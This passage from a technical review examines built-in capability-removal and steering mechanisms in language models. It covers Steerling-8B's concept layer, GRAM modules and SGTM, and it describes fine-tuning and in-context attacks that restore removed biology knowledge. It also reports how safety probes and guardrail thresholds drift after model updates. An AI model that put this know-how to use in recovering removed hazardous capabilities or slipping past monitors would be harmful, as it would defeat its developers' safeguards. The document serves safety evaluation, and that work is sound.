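The layer described in that post had no residual, only named and unknown concepts. This is hard to reconcile with a later Guide Labs test on models with 1.5 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that leaving out the residual reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The loss was also clearly worse throughout the run. Perhaps the two versions differed in some other way, but even 101,196 unknown concepts were not enough to replace the residual in that test.

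Guide Labs controlled for compute more carefully in the 2026 study. It trained four families of models, left-to-right and diffusion, each with and without the concept layer. For each family it set four compute budgets, and at each budget it trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more text. It then fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss at each budget. Comparing these lowest losses is fair to both designs because each is measured at its best size.

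### Is the offset small and fixed?

Guide Labs gives two inconsistent accounts of how the layer affects loss. The company concludes that the layer adds a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale, and its web page describes loss curves with the same slope and a constant gap. But its technical paper describes a shift in the slopes, and the gap can't be constant if the slopes differ.

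The measured slopes do differ. With $C$ as the training compute, the best loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.060}$ for left-to-right models without the layer and as $C^{-0.070}$ for those with it. For diffusion models, the exponents are $-0.053$ without the layer and $-0.072$ with it. The 90% intervals don't overlap in either pair. Taken literally, these exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss with the layer, relative to the loss without it, by about 2% in left-to-right models and 4% in diffusion models, and that the layer would eventually become an advantage.

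Guide Labs doesn't take the slopes literally. It suggests that the smallest models do badly because the concept list is far too large for them, which makes the curve look steeper than it really is. That is plausible when the layer takes up 89% of the parameters. If so, the experiment mostly shows small models improving as they become large enough for the list, and an 8-billion-parameter model is already well past that size. Its developer wants to know how much capability a model still loses once the layer's size hardly matters, and the slopes don't measure that.

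A second fit tries to estimate the loss that each family would approach with unlimited parameters and data:

| Family | Estimated limit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left-to-right with layer | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with layer | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

A concept layer can't make text itself more predictable, so the much lower limits with the layer are probably a product of the fit. The intervals are too wide to settle the matter, and they overlap within each pair. (The losses of the two kinds of model are not comparable with each other, because a diffusion model's loss is an estimated upper bound. Changing the method of estimation alone moved the limit for diffusion models between 1.9 and 3.4.)

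Another weakness is that only two compute budgets, $10^{19}$ and $3\times10^{19}$ operations, were used both with and without the layer, although a third pair is close ($10^{20}$ without it and $1.1\times10^{20}$ with it). Models without the layer used between $6\times10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations, and models with it used between $10^{19}$ and $3.09\times10^{20}$, so the largest budget has no model without the layer for comparison. Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the direct comparison covers about one.

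Guide Labs also plots the losses without listing them, so it is hard to say how small the offset is. This matters because a small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. If loss falls as $C^{-0.060}$, making up for a loss that is 1% too high takes

$$1.01^{1/0.060}\approx1.18$$

times the compute, and making up for 3% takes about 1.6 times. Roland and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting compute ratios. Guide Labs could do the same with its existing runs, and a ratio of 0.95 or 0.6 would mean much more to a developer than "small".

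The study makes it unlikely that the capability loss from the layer grows quickly over the range of sizes tested, but it doesn't show that the loss is constant.

### The forecast for Steerling-8B

Guide Labs also used the small diffusion models that had the layer to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72. A simpler fit, a straight line on logarithmic axes, was much less accurate, predicting 2.25.

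This is a respectable forecast over such a distance. But both the forecast and Steerling-8B are for models that have the layer, so comparing them can't show how much the layer reduces capability. The error of 0.11 also matters. Even if loss kept falling with compute as steeply as it did for the small models, lowering it from 2.72 to 2.61 would take about 1.8 times the compute, so the forecast could miss a reduction in capability that any developer would care about. Steerling-8B also trained on a different mixture of text from the small models, with more code, mathematics and synthetic data, so some of the agreement may be luck.

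### Steerling-8B against other companies' models

The evaluation of the full model compares it with six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The published average covers seven benchmarks. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
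| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11%, behind them. Guide Labs describes it as within about 10% of these models and ahead of those with comparable budgets. The lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Steerling-8B's score on that benchmark rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during the final 150 billion tokens of training, which included a lot of mathematics, so the gain reflects the choice of data more than the concept layer.

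LLaDA is the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model, is about the same size and used only about twice the compute. It scored 10 points higher on average and nearly 20 points higher on MMLU. The concept layer could explain some of that gap, but so could the data or the extra compute.

Guide Labs' own mistakes could be responsible too. It gradually masked more of the text during pretraining, and the model's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak in the second half of the run. The company attributes the drop to the masking, and the score recovered in the final training. In tests at 1.5 billion parameters, the same masking schedule had performed slightly better than the alternative. Those tests also didn't show that named and unknown concepts would start to overlap late in the full run. Since the small-scale tests missed both problems, they might also understate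 how much the layer reduces capability.

A second version of Steerling-8B, trained without the layer, would separate these explanations, but the evaluation doesn't include one. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall, if any, the layer causes, or whether it affects some abilities, such as factual recall, more than others. The comparison may have been left out because pretraining took 320 GPUs about three weeks and a second model would need nearly as much compute. A smaller next step would be to train pairs of models with 3 or 5 billion parameters, with and without the layer, on identical budgets.

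Guide Labs ran one controlled experiment at full size. Starting from the same pretrained model, it trained two versions on 10 billion tokens and gave one of them extra training in responding to added concepts. The extra training changed each of five benchmark scores by less than 2 points, some up and some down, so teaching the model to respond to its handle had little effect on capability. The experiment didn't measure the effect of adding the layer itself.

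### Measured costs

The capability losses below are in different units and come from very different tests, so they can't be used to rank the handles. They also don't include labelling or engineering work. A low figure can mean that the benchmark was too coarse to detect a loss.

| Handle | Model | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues' strict bottleneck, full list | Bird classifier | Ordinary classifier | 2.4 to 6.5 points of accuracy |
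| Espinosa Zarlenga's strict bottleneck, 22 of 112 attributes | Bird classifier | Same list with a side channel | 26 points of accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues' concept layer, added by fine-tuning | Llama 3, 8 billion | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Perplexity between 9% lower and 97% higher |
| Steerling-8B's concept layer, built in from the start | 8 billion | Other companies' models, with more compute | About 6 points behind on average, cause unknown |
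| GRAM's removable modules | 5 billion | Ordinary model trained on all the data | Compute ratio of 0.96 on general text |
| NULLs' neurons for each source | 1 billion | Transformer with as many parameters | None found on four benchmarks |
| EMO's topic groups of experts | 128 experts per block | Ordinary mixture-of-experts model | About 2 points on school mathematics, little elsewhere |
| REX's added experts, after cleanup | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Original model | On MMLU, 2.3 points with the experts on and 5.2 with them off |
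| CLEAR's gated refusal adapter | Llama 3, 8 billion | Original model | 1.6 points on school mathematics, 3.2 on MMLU |

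## Testing whether a switched-off capability is gone

When an operator turns off a language model's virology module, the model does worse on virology papers. The model may have lost the knowledge (removal), or the knowledge may still be in the remaining weights while something stops the model from using it (suppression). An ordinary benchmark can give the same result in both cases.

Further training shows whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. A little fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge by undoing whatever blocks it, because the weights that produce the right answers are still there. A model that has lost the knowledge has to learn it again from text.

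The clearest test is to fine-tune the model on some of the target facts and then ask about the others. Suppose a model has memorised invented phone numbers for Ann and Bob, and its developer tries to remove both. If fine-tuning on Ann's number also brings back Bob's, then Bob's must still have been in the weights, because the new training text didn't contain it. The test is less conclusive for virology, because any paper on viruses teaches vocabulary and background that help with other papers. Even a model that knows nothing about viruses will improve, so an evaluator needs something to compare the improvement with.

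### A test in four steps

1. Measure the target subject with the part on and with it off.
2. Take the same measurement on a model that never saw the target data.
3. Run an elicitation test: fine-tune both models on the same fixed amount of target text, and measure how far each one recovers.
4. With the part off, measure everything else that the model should still be able to do.

A very high loss with the part off does not always mean the capability is gone. If a developer lowered the logit of "virus" by 5 in every context, the loss on virology papers would rise sharply, though the model would know as much as before. Shilov and colleagues guard against this by training one constant for each token in the vocabulary and adding it to that token's logit before they measure the loss. In this example, the constant for "virus" would be near 5 and the loss would return to normal. They also found that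 after they deleted SGTM's biology weights, many tokens in biology text had moderately higher losses, rather than a few having extreme ones, as one would expect from a model that knows less biology in general.

The model trained without the data is a realistic target for removal, since a model can infer part of a subject from other text. Ghosal and colleagues found that a model retrained without the only article stating certain facts could still answer questions about them. Without that comparison, they would have counted these facts as failures of removal. But the comparison is expensive because it requires pretraining a second model. A developer who builds modules to avoid doing that will probably have to run the comparison on smaller models.

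It also helps to apply the same fine-tuning to a model that has had post-hoc unlearning. If that model doesn't recover the capability either, the test is probably too weak to tell removal from suppression.

A low score after fine-tuning can also mean that the whole model is poor. When Roland and colleagues tried the older DEMix design on their set of children's stories, its compute ratio on the removed topics was only 0.30 after fine-tuning, but its ratio on general text was also low, at 0.25.

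### How far GRAM's removed subjects came back

In the main GRAM experiment, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each 800-million-parameter model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each removed subject. That is about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the text available for training each module. They made up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on other text from the same subject. Otherwise, a model that had started to memorise the sample might have seemed not to recover.

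Filtering, GRAM and LoRA all resisted this attack well, while MaxEnt, the post-hoc unlearning method, lost most of its effect. Roland and colleagues plot these results without listing them, but they do list the figures for a smaller version of the test on the children's stories. There they used 128 sequences from each removed topic, or about 33,000 tokens, and 75 training steps. The last column is the share of the gap to the ordinary model (a ratio of 1) that fine-tuning closed:

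| Method | Ratio on removed topics | After fine-tuning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

These results don't distinguish GRAM from filtering. Both recovered somewhat, as any model would after fine-tuning on new stories about the topic. LoRA appears to do best, but its ratio on general text was also lower (0.84, against 0.94 for GRAM), so part of its advantage may come from the model being weaker overall. MaxEnt's ratio was already the highest before fine-tuning, and afterwards the model was nearly back to the baseline. Roland and colleagues conclude that MaxEnt suppresses capabilities rather than removing them.

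### Relearning biology and Harry Potter

Shilov and colleagues turned the question around. Instead of fixing the amount of fine-tuning, they measured how much of it each model needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology. Half of the fine-tuning text was biology and half was other Wikipedia articles. They compared SGTM with the two filters and with RMU, another post-hoc unlearning method:

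| Method | Steps to match the ordinary model | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM, reserved weights deleted | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The original training text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model needed about two thirds as much text to relearn the subject as the ordinary model had used to learn it, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. This is good evidence that SGTM removed most of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

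SGTM was also a slightly worse model in general, which might have slowed its recovery. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on filtered models that they had stopped training early to make them equally weak on other subjects. In the later stages of fine-tuning, SGTM recovered along the same curve as the weakly filtered model, so its small lead over that model in the table may reflect SGTM's general weakness rather than better removal.

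In the Harry Potter test of NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned on one portion of the books and measured the loss on another, which comes closer to the ideal of training on some facts and testing on others. An ordinary model treated with the unlearning method NPO recovered within 10 steps. The NULLs model, with the books' mask off, relearned the books at nearly the same speed as a model that had never seen them.

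Another test used an automatic search, without training the model further, to find the shortest prompt that would make it reproduce a given passage. If a prompt of 10 tokens produces a passage of 30, the passage was probably in the weights, since the prompt is too short to contain it. With the mask off, the NULLs model needed prompts about as long as those needed by a model that had never seen the books. Both results apply only to an attacker who can't turn the mask back on, as someone with the full set of weights could.

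### What a small budget can show

Roland and colleagues say that their budget represents a limited adversary, and that more data or computing power should partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. Their comparison with LoRA shows how limited this adversary is, because training an adapter on about 40 million tokens of virology papers, mixed with general text, brought their filtered base model to a ratio of about 0.95 on virology. A GRAM model with its module deleted is presumably about as easy to retrain, so an attacker who had the weights and the same papers could restore nearly all of the virology capability with a small fraction of the original training compute.

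The fixed budget also complicates an encouraging result from the scaling experiment, in which larger models recovered less of the removed subjects. In the models with 50 million parameters, each module was trained on only about 2.4 million tokens, and the elicitation sample was equivalent to more than a fifth of that. At 5 billion parameters, each module was trained on about 250 million tokens, and the same sample was equivalent to only 0.2%. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this makes weaker recovery at larger sizes unsurprising. Increasing the budget with model size would be a fairer test of whether removal becomes more robust.

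O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with a much larger training budget of 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. They still describe this as not very large, because anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be harder to get than compute. The test questions and texts on hazardous biology they used cost over $200,000 to create, and text with dangerous details should be harder to assemble. This argument is much stronger for unpublished laboratory know-how than for the virology papers in GRAM's module, which come from a public archive.

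An unsuccessful attack, however large its budget, can't prove that a stronger one would fail. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case. A developer should therefore publish the whole recovery curve, with the amount of unique text and the number of steps, alongside the curve for a filtered model.

The test is worth running even on a model whose weights never leave the company. Customers can't fine-tune the model, but if the capability recovers quickly when the company does, the knowledge is still in the model and an unusual prompt might bring it out.

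### Ways around a handle

The capability can survive because weights outside the removable part have also learned it. In GRAM, this depends on the auxiliary spread, the setting that lets a module's text train the shared weights too. On the children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the post-fine-tuning ratio on removed topics from 0.78 to 0.97, so at the top setting a little fine-tuning almost restored the capability. The ratio at that setting was 0.89 before fine-tuning, which gives some warning but understates how much of the capability can be recovered.

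Other parts of a network can also compensate for a part that an operator removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar behaviour for individual attention heads across ordinary pretraining text, but the compensation was incomplete and noisy. Sometimes a backup takes over, and in other cases, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, a part that had been suppressing the answer suppresses it less.

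Suppose part A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and part B responds to A by subtracting 2. Together they add 1. If an operator deletes A, B stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 3. A part's direct contribution to the output can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of deleting it, which is a reason to be careful with scores that add up contributions, such as Steerling-8B's. Running the model with the part off, as Roland and colleagues did, avoids the problem because the measured loss includes any compensation. These studies used ordinary models, and GRAM's shared weights may behave differently because they often train with every module off.

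In a model with a concept bottleneck, a switched-off capability can survive in the side channel, which consists of unlabelled neurons. If an operator sets "virology" to zero but these neurons also encode the topic, the output layer can still use it, much as information leaks past the named concepts in a classifier. An evaluator can check for this by training a small separate classifier to detect the topic from the side channel alone. This classifier should be able to detect nonlinear patterns, because the training methods used for language models so far discourage only linear ones. If it detects the topic, the information is present, but the model might not use it. The evaluator would then have to suppress the concept and test whether the model still answers questions about the subject.

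Finally, someone can supply the missing knowledge from outside, in the prompt or through search and other tools. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM, and the same is presumably true of GRAM.

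O'Brien and colleagues found one partial defence, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its hidden states when it processes harmful text. Models with this defence resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

They also point out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That seems fair for a single fact, but it is less reassuring when the model can search by itself, read hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. Such a model should be tested with whatever tools it will have in deployment, since a module that makes a large difference in a closed-book exam may make very little once the model can look things up.

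### Checking where the knowledge is

Elicitation can show that a model still holds some knowledge, but not which weights store it. If we search for those weights afterwards, we have no independent way to check that we found the right ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing in advance which weights will store the knowledge.

The researchers took 1,200 synthetic profiles, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, from an existing collection. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. They then continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training on ordinary text could update every weight, but training on text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group. SGTM uses the same kind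 of gradient masking. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorised too few details to be useful.

The researchers next used three post-hoc unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three. To check whether a method had changed the right weights, they used AUC, which here is the chance that the method singled out a random weight from the target groups more strongly than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that edits weights indiscriminately gets 0.5.

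Of the three methods, SimNPO suppressed email addresses best in the smaller model. The model's answers still matched 18% of the tokens in the addresses, compared with 37% and 63% for the other two methods. But SimNPO's AUC was only 0.515, so it stopped most of the correct output while changing weights almost at random with respect to where the addresses were stored. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple method that could change only the target weights. Its AUC was 0.915, which is high by design, and the model's answers matched just 1.6% of the tokens.

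They then fine-tuned each model on the details of people who were in neither the set to forget nor the set to keep, and prompted it 200 times. Any forgotten address the model produced must have survived in the weights or been guessable from the name. Two of the unlearning methods leaked a large share of the addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and the reference method leaked the fewest. This supports the idea that targeting the right weights makes removal last.

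On phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the reference method did, even though its changes to the weights were poorly targeted. The two methods also use different training objectives, so the choice of weights may not explain the whole difference on email addresses.

The same idea would help test built-in handles. Before training, a developer could plant one set of invented facts in the virology text and a similar set in the general text. With the module off, the model should be able to answer questions about the second set but not the first. Fine-tuning on a few of the invented virology facts shouldn't bring back the rest. If the facts are arbitrary, like licence numbers, the model couldn't work them out from general knowledge, so this check wouldn't need a second model trained on filtered data.

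Passing this test would be necessary, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the capability is gone. A planted licence number is unrelated to the rest of the training text, whereas understanding how viruses mutate draws on general biology. A module could therefore hold every planted number while much of the model's knowledge of virology remained in the shared weights.

### What loss misses about real tasks

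Most of these results are reported as loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Loss is convenient because it works on small models and doesn't require an exam, and Roland and colleagues note that it usually predicts performance on other tasks well. But it averages over all the words in a paper. Two models could have the same loss on virology papers even if one is slightly vague about everything and the other lacks a single technique that a dangerous project depends on, so loss alone can't show which model is safer.

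Shilov and colleagues accept that a higher loss doesn't conclusively show that a dangerous capability is gone. They had little choice but to rely on loss, because their models were too small for their answers to questions about hazardous biology to be informative.

Testing a model with questions can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. A model could appear to know the subject, or to recover it after fine-tuning, just by getting better at taking tests. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

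Even a well-made exam mostly tests facts. Someone who misuses a model would more likely want help with a long task, such as planning an experiment, working out why it failed and deciding what to try next. General reasoning and tools can make up for some missing facts in such a task, but a single missing fact can also stop it, so neither the loss nor an exam score predicts the outcome well. A more direct test would give a harmless task of this kind to the model with its module off, the same model with the module on, and a filtered model, all with the same tools, and have specialists grade the results. The published tests of GRAM and SGTM cover only loss and samples of text, and those of NULLs add only fill-in-the-blank questions and attempts to extract the books.

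## Checking that a handle still works after further training

A handle that works after pretraining may not work in the model that customers use, because developers usually apply instruction tuning and reinforcement learning before release and keep updating the model afterward. Each stage changes the weights to lower a new loss or earn a new reward. Unless the developer keeps training with the losses that gave a part its label, nothing in the new training ensures that the part still does what its label says.

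A toy model shows how a side channel can take over part of a named concept's role. Let the output be $y=ak+bs$, where $k$ is the concept's strength and $s$ is a side channel that has come to carry the same information, so that $s=k$. At first $a=1$ and $b=0$. Setting $a=b=0.5$ gives the same output, so the loss is also the same. Weight decay, a routine part of training that keeps weights small, pushes training toward the second setting because $0.5^2+0.5^2$ is less than $1^2$. If training reaches that setting, setting the concept to zero has half its former effect, even though no benchmark score has changed.

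Modules can fail in a simpler way. If the post-training data includes questions about viruses and training on them updates every weight, some of the new virology knowledge goes into the shared weights, and switching the module off won't remove it.

### Steerling-8B after two more stages

The most direct evidence comes from Steerling-8B, whose concept layer Guide Labs measured after pretraining, after mid-training on another 150 billion tokens, and after instruction tuning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* doesn't mention freezing any weights in either later stage, so the concept vectors and everything beneath them could change.

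Guide Labs did keep the concept losses. It switched them off in mid-training only for four phases of 90 steps each, which taught the model to respond to added concepts. In instruction tuning, it applied them to the last reply in each conversation, using labels from the same annotator that had labelled the pretraining text. The scores were:

| Score | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
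|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of predictions from the concept layer | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between names and favoured tokens, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The last row is encouraging. When Guide Labs reduced teacher forcing to zero while pretraining smaller models, the match stalled near 2.6. The company did the same during the full model's mid-training, but by then the concepts had already acquired their meanings, and they kept them at least while the concept loss stayed on.

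The independence loss is more worrying. It rose by 85% during instruction tuning and ended well above its level after pretraining, a level Guide Labs had already treated as a problem. The company takes the rise to mean that named and unknown concepts overlap more. It isn't sure why, but suggests that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in pretraining text.

Overlap is what lets a side channel take over in the toy model, and the other three scores would probably not show the takeover. The share in the third row counts named and unknown concepts together. The match depends on which tokens a concept's vector favours, not on how much the model uses the concept. The concept loss measures only detection, and does so coarsely. If ten of the 33,732 concepts apply to a passage, a model that gives every concept the same tiny probability has an average loss of about 0.0027, so a score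 rounded to 0.002 could hide a large change in accuracy.

On the other hand, the independence loss may exaggerate the overlap. For $B$ tokens and hidden states of $d$ numbers, it is

$$\frac{1}{d^2(B-1)}\,\lVert \Psi^\top\Phi\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the named and unknown parts of the hidden states, with their averages subtracted. This measures covariance, which grows with the size of the numbers as well as with how closely they are related. If both parts simply became 17% larger, the loss would rise by a factor of $1.17^4\approx1.87$, which is about the rise that Guide Labs measured. Reporting a correlation would settle this.

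Guide Labs reports no steering scores after instruction tuning, although that stage dropped the losses that had taught the model to respond to added concepts. Two training runs give a hint that this response can fade. In a trial of 10 billion tokens, the steering phases raised the combined score for concept and quality from 1.088 to 1.189. The full mid-training run put the same phases near the start, followed them with ordinary training, and finished at 1.148. But the two runs used different mixtures of text, so the lower score may not be due to fading.

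The controls still have some effect in the instruction-tuned model, which Guide Labs offers by invitation through a chat service called Clarity. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) amplify "Marine Sea Life" for a question about African fauna and get an answer about fish. They also suppress "Person-Role Nouns" and get a gender-neutral description of a computer scientist. The company picked both examples, so they don't show how often the controls fail. Steerling-8B has had no reinforcement learning.

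### What post-training might do to GRAM

There is less evidence about how removable modules behave after further training. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would reinforce or erode the separation between GRAM's modules and its core.

Erosion could happen by accident. If 0.1% of a post-training set of a billion tokens concerns virology, that is a million tokens, about twice as many as Roland and colleagues used in their elicitation test. The developer would in effect be running a mild version of that attack on the shared weights. It would be milder than the test because post-training mixes the virology examples with other data and repeats them a few times at most, whereas the test allowed up to 200 passes.

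A developer could also label the post-training data and keep using GRAM's routing rules, so that virology examples mostly update the virology module. GRAFT shows that routing can work during reinforcement learning, though with adapters added to a finished model. The developer would also have to turn modules on and off during post-training. If every module stays on, the version with virology off, which most customers would get, won't have been trained to follow instructions. None of this has been tested, and I would not assume that a separation measured before post-training still holds afterwards.

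### Detectors trained on an earlier version

Some handles depend on a detector that reads hidden states, as CLEAR's gate does. Recent work provides good evidence on what happens to such detectors when the underlying model changes.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models, and tested the probes again.

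Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered probe AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, AUC fell that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also quantised. In about 14% of the fine-tuned cases, AUC ended below 0.70, the minimum Duan had set in advance for a usable probe. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those for refusals were the least.

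The result was the same whether Duan merged the adapter into the weights or left it detachable. So an operator who attaches one adapter to a model may disable a detector that controls another adapter. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared.

Refusal probes don't stay stable in every model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 8 to 10 points of AUC after fine-tuning on refusals. Both studies used prompts from XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

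A stable AUC isn't enough either, because it measures only how well the scores rank prompts, and an operator also has to pick a threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but many harmless prompts can cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC changed by at most 0.006 across the 18 main comparisons. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause that increase.

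In 11 of those comparisons, the rate of false alarms at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim restored the intended rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which required no new labels. This corrects the rate of false alarms, but the probe may catch fewer harmful prompts than before, and checking for that requires a labelled test.

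There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that tested frozen probes across the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two models, and found that most of the loss in performance came after the supervised stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found no trend in the accuracy of a probe refitted at successive steps of reinforcement learning, so the probed information stayed readable. The paper also notes that a probe kept from an earlier checkpoint can lose accuracy.

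All of these probes were fitted to finished models, and nothing in the later training was designed to keep them working. Their results are therefore a fair guide to how well a built-in concept layer would keep working if the developer dropped its losses during further training. The layer would probably do better if the developer kept those losses.

### Features and adapters on a new base model

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the hidden states of a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning on several tasks. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed at 0.96 or above. But when an autoencoder trained on the original model converted these hidden states into features, the similarity between the features in a late layer fell to 0.56 after 2,000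 examples of logical inference, and to 0.71 after mathematics or safety training. Features in an early layer changed much less.

The two results are compatible. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either vector, which is easily enough to switch individual features on or off. The fall means that an operator can't rely on a setting chosen for the old model. It doesn't prove that the features lost their meaning, since a model trained on a new task ought to use different ones.

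*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for Dream-7B, a diffusion model. Autoencoders trained on the base version worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested. The exception was the deepest layer, which is unfortunately the closest match to the position of Steerling-8B's concept layer.

None of these experiments moves an old adapter to a new base model, but the arithmetic gives reason for caution. If an update changes the weights from $W$ to $W+D$ and the incoming hidden state from $h$ to $h'$, the output becomes

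$$(W+D)h'+g\,BAh'.$$

The adapter learned to correct the old $Wh$. In the earlier example, $W$ contributed 2 and the adapter −3, so the total was negative and the next step blocked it. If the update raises the base model's contribution to 4 and the adapter still contributes −3, the total is 1 and the signal passes. Setting $g=0$ still gives exactly the base model's output, but the base model is now the updated one, which may be less safe than the old one.

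Further training can also break a gate. The key-gated adapters recognise a key by its hidden state, which an update may change, so a valid key might stop working. FlexOlmo's experts have a similar weakness because each data owner trained one to work beside a particular frozen model. If the developer updates that model, the owners may have to retrain their experts.

### Inputs unlike the training data

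A handle can also fail when the weights stay the same but the inputs change. A hospital might buy a new x-ray machine, for instance, or birdwatchers might start sending photographs taken at night.

The earlier goldfinch example shows how corrections can fail. After the birder enters "black wing", the goldfinch scores 3 and the warbler 1. Suppose the model also has a side channel that normally helps a little, but adds 4 to the warbler's score under an unfamiliar kind of lighting. The warbler then wins 5 to 3, and the goldfinch's probability is only 12%. Every named concept is already right, so the operator has nothing left to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem leakage poisoning in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025).

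A strict bottleneck without leakage would avoid this, because correcting all the concepts would overwrite everything that the strange lighting had affected. The main argument against relying on benign leakage is that it improves accuracy on familiar inputs but adds a risk on unfamiliar ones, so a developer should plot the correction curve twice, once on ordinary test images and once on images from a different source, such as another hospital. If the first curve rises while the second stays flat, the operator can't depend on corrections for unfamiliar images, where the model is most likely to need them.

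### Models that learn while in use

A model can also regain removed knowledge after release, by reading about it or working it out. In the discussion of the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, the reply to this worry was that relearning would take a lot of resources and that a company could watch for it. That reply covered only text in the prompt, which the model loses when the conversation ends.

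Many systems also let a model save notes. This weakens the argument based on the effort of working something out, because the model has to do it only once. Fine-tuning the weights wouldn't reveal knowledge stored in notes, so an evaluator has to test the whole system, first with its saved notes and then without them.

If the model keeps updating its weights during use, every conversation becomes training data. The sample in GRAM's elicitation test was about 500,000 tokens, or 100 papers of 5,000 tokens each, and it restored only part of the removed capability. The 40 million tokens that almost fully trained a virology adapter would be about 8,000 such papers. One customer is unlikely to supply that many, but a model that learns from all its customers could reach that total quickly. A sensible precaution is to count the tokens the model has learned from on each removed subject, and to retest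 when the count reaches a set limit rather than on a set date.

### A retest schedule

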